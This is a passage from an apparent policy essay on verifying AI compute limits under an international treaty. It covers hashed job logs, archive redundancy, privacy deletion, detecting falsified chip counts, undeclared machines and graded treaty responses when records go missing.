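Laboratories will object that inspectors could use these records to steal their work. Digests are safer than copies, but short, predictable data can be recovered by guessing the contents and checking whether the digests match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this risk for chatbot text, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words). A model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so anyone can compute the digest of every one-token message and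 find the match. A specialized chip that tried 200 trillion digests a second for a month could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each digest over many messages.

Single job entries need a long random value for the same reason. There is less need for one with a digest of a whole log file, because the file contains much more that an outsider can't predict.

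Disk images carry a greater risk, because a disk's free space may contain anything that was ever on it. The simplest protection is to keep the job records on separate machines that never hold model weights or training data. Inspectors could then copy those disks without copying a model. They could also leave encrypted images at the site under a joint seal and open them only if a simpler check fails. Baker and colleagues describe a similar practice at the IAEA, whose inspectors read device logs on site under the owner's supervision.

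Logs forwarded to inspectors can also reveal secrets, since a database command can contain the name of a secret project. The laboratory could encrypt the text of each command and leave only the time, the entry number and the kind of action readable. Inspectors would see at once that someone had changed an old job, but would need the laboratory's key to see which one.

None of this will satisfy a government that regards its AI projects as military secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that in some futures the code and models could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Job records reveal less than code, but they still show how much computing a country uses and when. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside such legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which negotiators would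 have to address.

### Duties to delete personal data

A rule against deleting anything for two years conflicts with privacy law and with promises to customers. Baker and colleagues note that users' prompts may contain medical records or state secrets, and that some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored.

The job list needs no personal data except a staff number for whoever made each entry. The two-year rule could therefore cover jobs, chips, dates and payments, while a much shorter rule covered prompts and training data. Inspectors could use the digests to choose a random sample of the prompts and training data, and ask the laboratory to keep only that sample. The inspectors must make the choice themselves, because if a fixed rule selected data by digest, a laboratory could make tiny changes to an item it wanted to hide until the item's digest fell outside the sample.

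Some personal data will end up in the protected tables anyway. The laboratory could encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy that key when the person asks for deletion. The encrypted bytes would stay in place, so the old digests would still match. This exception must never apply to the number of chips or days, or a forger could use a false privacy request to delete job 48213.

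### Cost and ordinary failures

Disks are cheap, and Baker and colleagues estimate that even storing the data users send to a large model adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Staff cost more, because the laboratory needs people to run the archive and the inspectorate needs people who can judge whether a late-night index rebuild was an emergency. The laboratory must also plan maintenance around the notice period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Forwarded logs and hourly digests reduce that work because inspectors can limit their visits to laboratories whose records do not match.

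Accidental failures are a more serious difficulty, because large computer systems break often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. From such data, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a centre with 200,000 chips. Storage fails too, and if the archive lost one log file in 10,000 by accident, the example laboratory would lose ten or eleven a year.

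A second archive in another building makes such losses much rarer. If each archive independently lost one file in 10,000, about one file in 100 million would be lost from both. The laboratory would then have roughly one chance in 1,000 of losing both copies of any file in a year. Real failures are less independent, since one software bug can damage both copies, so the archives should use different software.

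The timing of losses also helps inspectors tell real accidents from false claims of accident. A laboratory that reports a missing file within a day does so before it knows which jobs the inspectors will ask about. The inspectorate can learn each laboratory's normal failure rate and look for losses that cluster around large jobs or announced visits.

These arguments need testing on real servers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site for verification methods, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. A similar team could have a month to try to change one number in the example job list, using the access a storage owner would have.

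### False entries and undeclared machines

Storage rules preserve whatever the laboratory writes first. To catch a job that was false from the start, inspectors have to compare the record with something else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calculates a customer's computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as follows:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

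Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Over 19 days, 4,096 chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, while 512 chips perform 3.4 × 10²³. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁴ operations, falsely recording 512 chips instead of 4,096 would make a run that broke the limit appear to comply.

The false entry leaves 19 days on 3,584 chips unexplained, a total of 68,096 chip-days. The laboratory must either claim the chips were idle, which the power records may contradict, or invent other jobs for them. Inspectors could ask to rerun part of an invented job, so the laboratory would need code and data that fit it. Shavit's chip-level digests would provide another check if the chips had the necessary software.

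The storage rules make this kind of lie harder to maintain. Without them, a laboratory could wait until it knew which records the inspectors wanted, then edit the job list, the bills and the allocation log to agree. With hourly digests, it has to falsify all three consistently on 3 March and can't correct a mistake later without leaving evidence.

A laboratory could avoid the whole system by running job 48213 on machines it never declared. Harack and colleagues note that showing inspectors an official record system does not prove that no secret parallel system exists. Storage rules can't solve this problem, which requires tracking chips from the factory, watching for unexplained electricity use, and protecting employees who report a hidden site. Baker and colleagues observe that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, but are unsure how many would speak out against a determined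 government.

### When a required trace is missing

The treaty's response to a missing record needs to grow with the amount of computing the record could hide. A laboratory will be tempted to lose a record whenever the penalty for losing it is smaller than the penalty for what the record would reveal. But an automatic finding of guilt would also punish laboratories whose disks had failed.

The inspectorate can measure this with compute accounting. If both archives lose the records of 10,000 chips for two days, it can treat those 20,000 chip-days as unverified. The chips assumed above could perform up to 6.9 × 10²³ operations in that time, which is below the limit of 10²⁴. A second loss of the same size would bring the total to 1.4 × 10²⁴, enough to conceal a prohibited run. The laboratory would carry the unverified amount forward until it found other evidence of what the chips had done.

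Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a shutdown of the suspect computers. Applied to missing records, they could work like this:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| One copy is missing and the other matches its digest | The laboratory restores the copy and explains the failure |
| Both copies are missing, but the unverified computing is below the limit | Inspectors image the disks, interview staff and check power records |
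| Unverified computing exceeds the limit | More intrusive inspection, with a pause on the computers concerned if a run might still be under way |
| A file exists but does not match its digest | Inspectors recompute the digest on a clean machine, then treat the file as altered unless the laboratory can show damage |
| The laboratory refuses access | A violation of the treaty in itself, and a presumption that it broke the limit |

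A mismatched digest deserves a harsher response than a missing file. Disks fail often, but the damage usually leaves a file unreadable or full of errors and rarely turns one plausible number into another. If a log file from 3 March is readable, has valid checksums and records 512 chips, but doesn't match its digest, a disk fault is very unlikely to be the cause.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a country from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. If a laboratory loses records, the penalty could be a temporary cut in its permitted computing, in proportion to the unverified amount. An honest laboratory could tolerate this after a rare double failure. However, a laboratory that had cheated would lose roughly as much computing as it had hidden and still keep the trained model, so a cut alone is too weak when compliance with the limit is in doubt.

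Someone has to judge a laboratory's explanations for missing records, and a rival country's inspectors will have reasons to reject them. Arms control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts from both sides to settle such questions. A similar commission could agree on normal failure rates and acceptable explanations before any records go missing. It should also set a deadline for resolving disputes, since a laboratory that can argue for months about a broken disk may have time to finish the training run.
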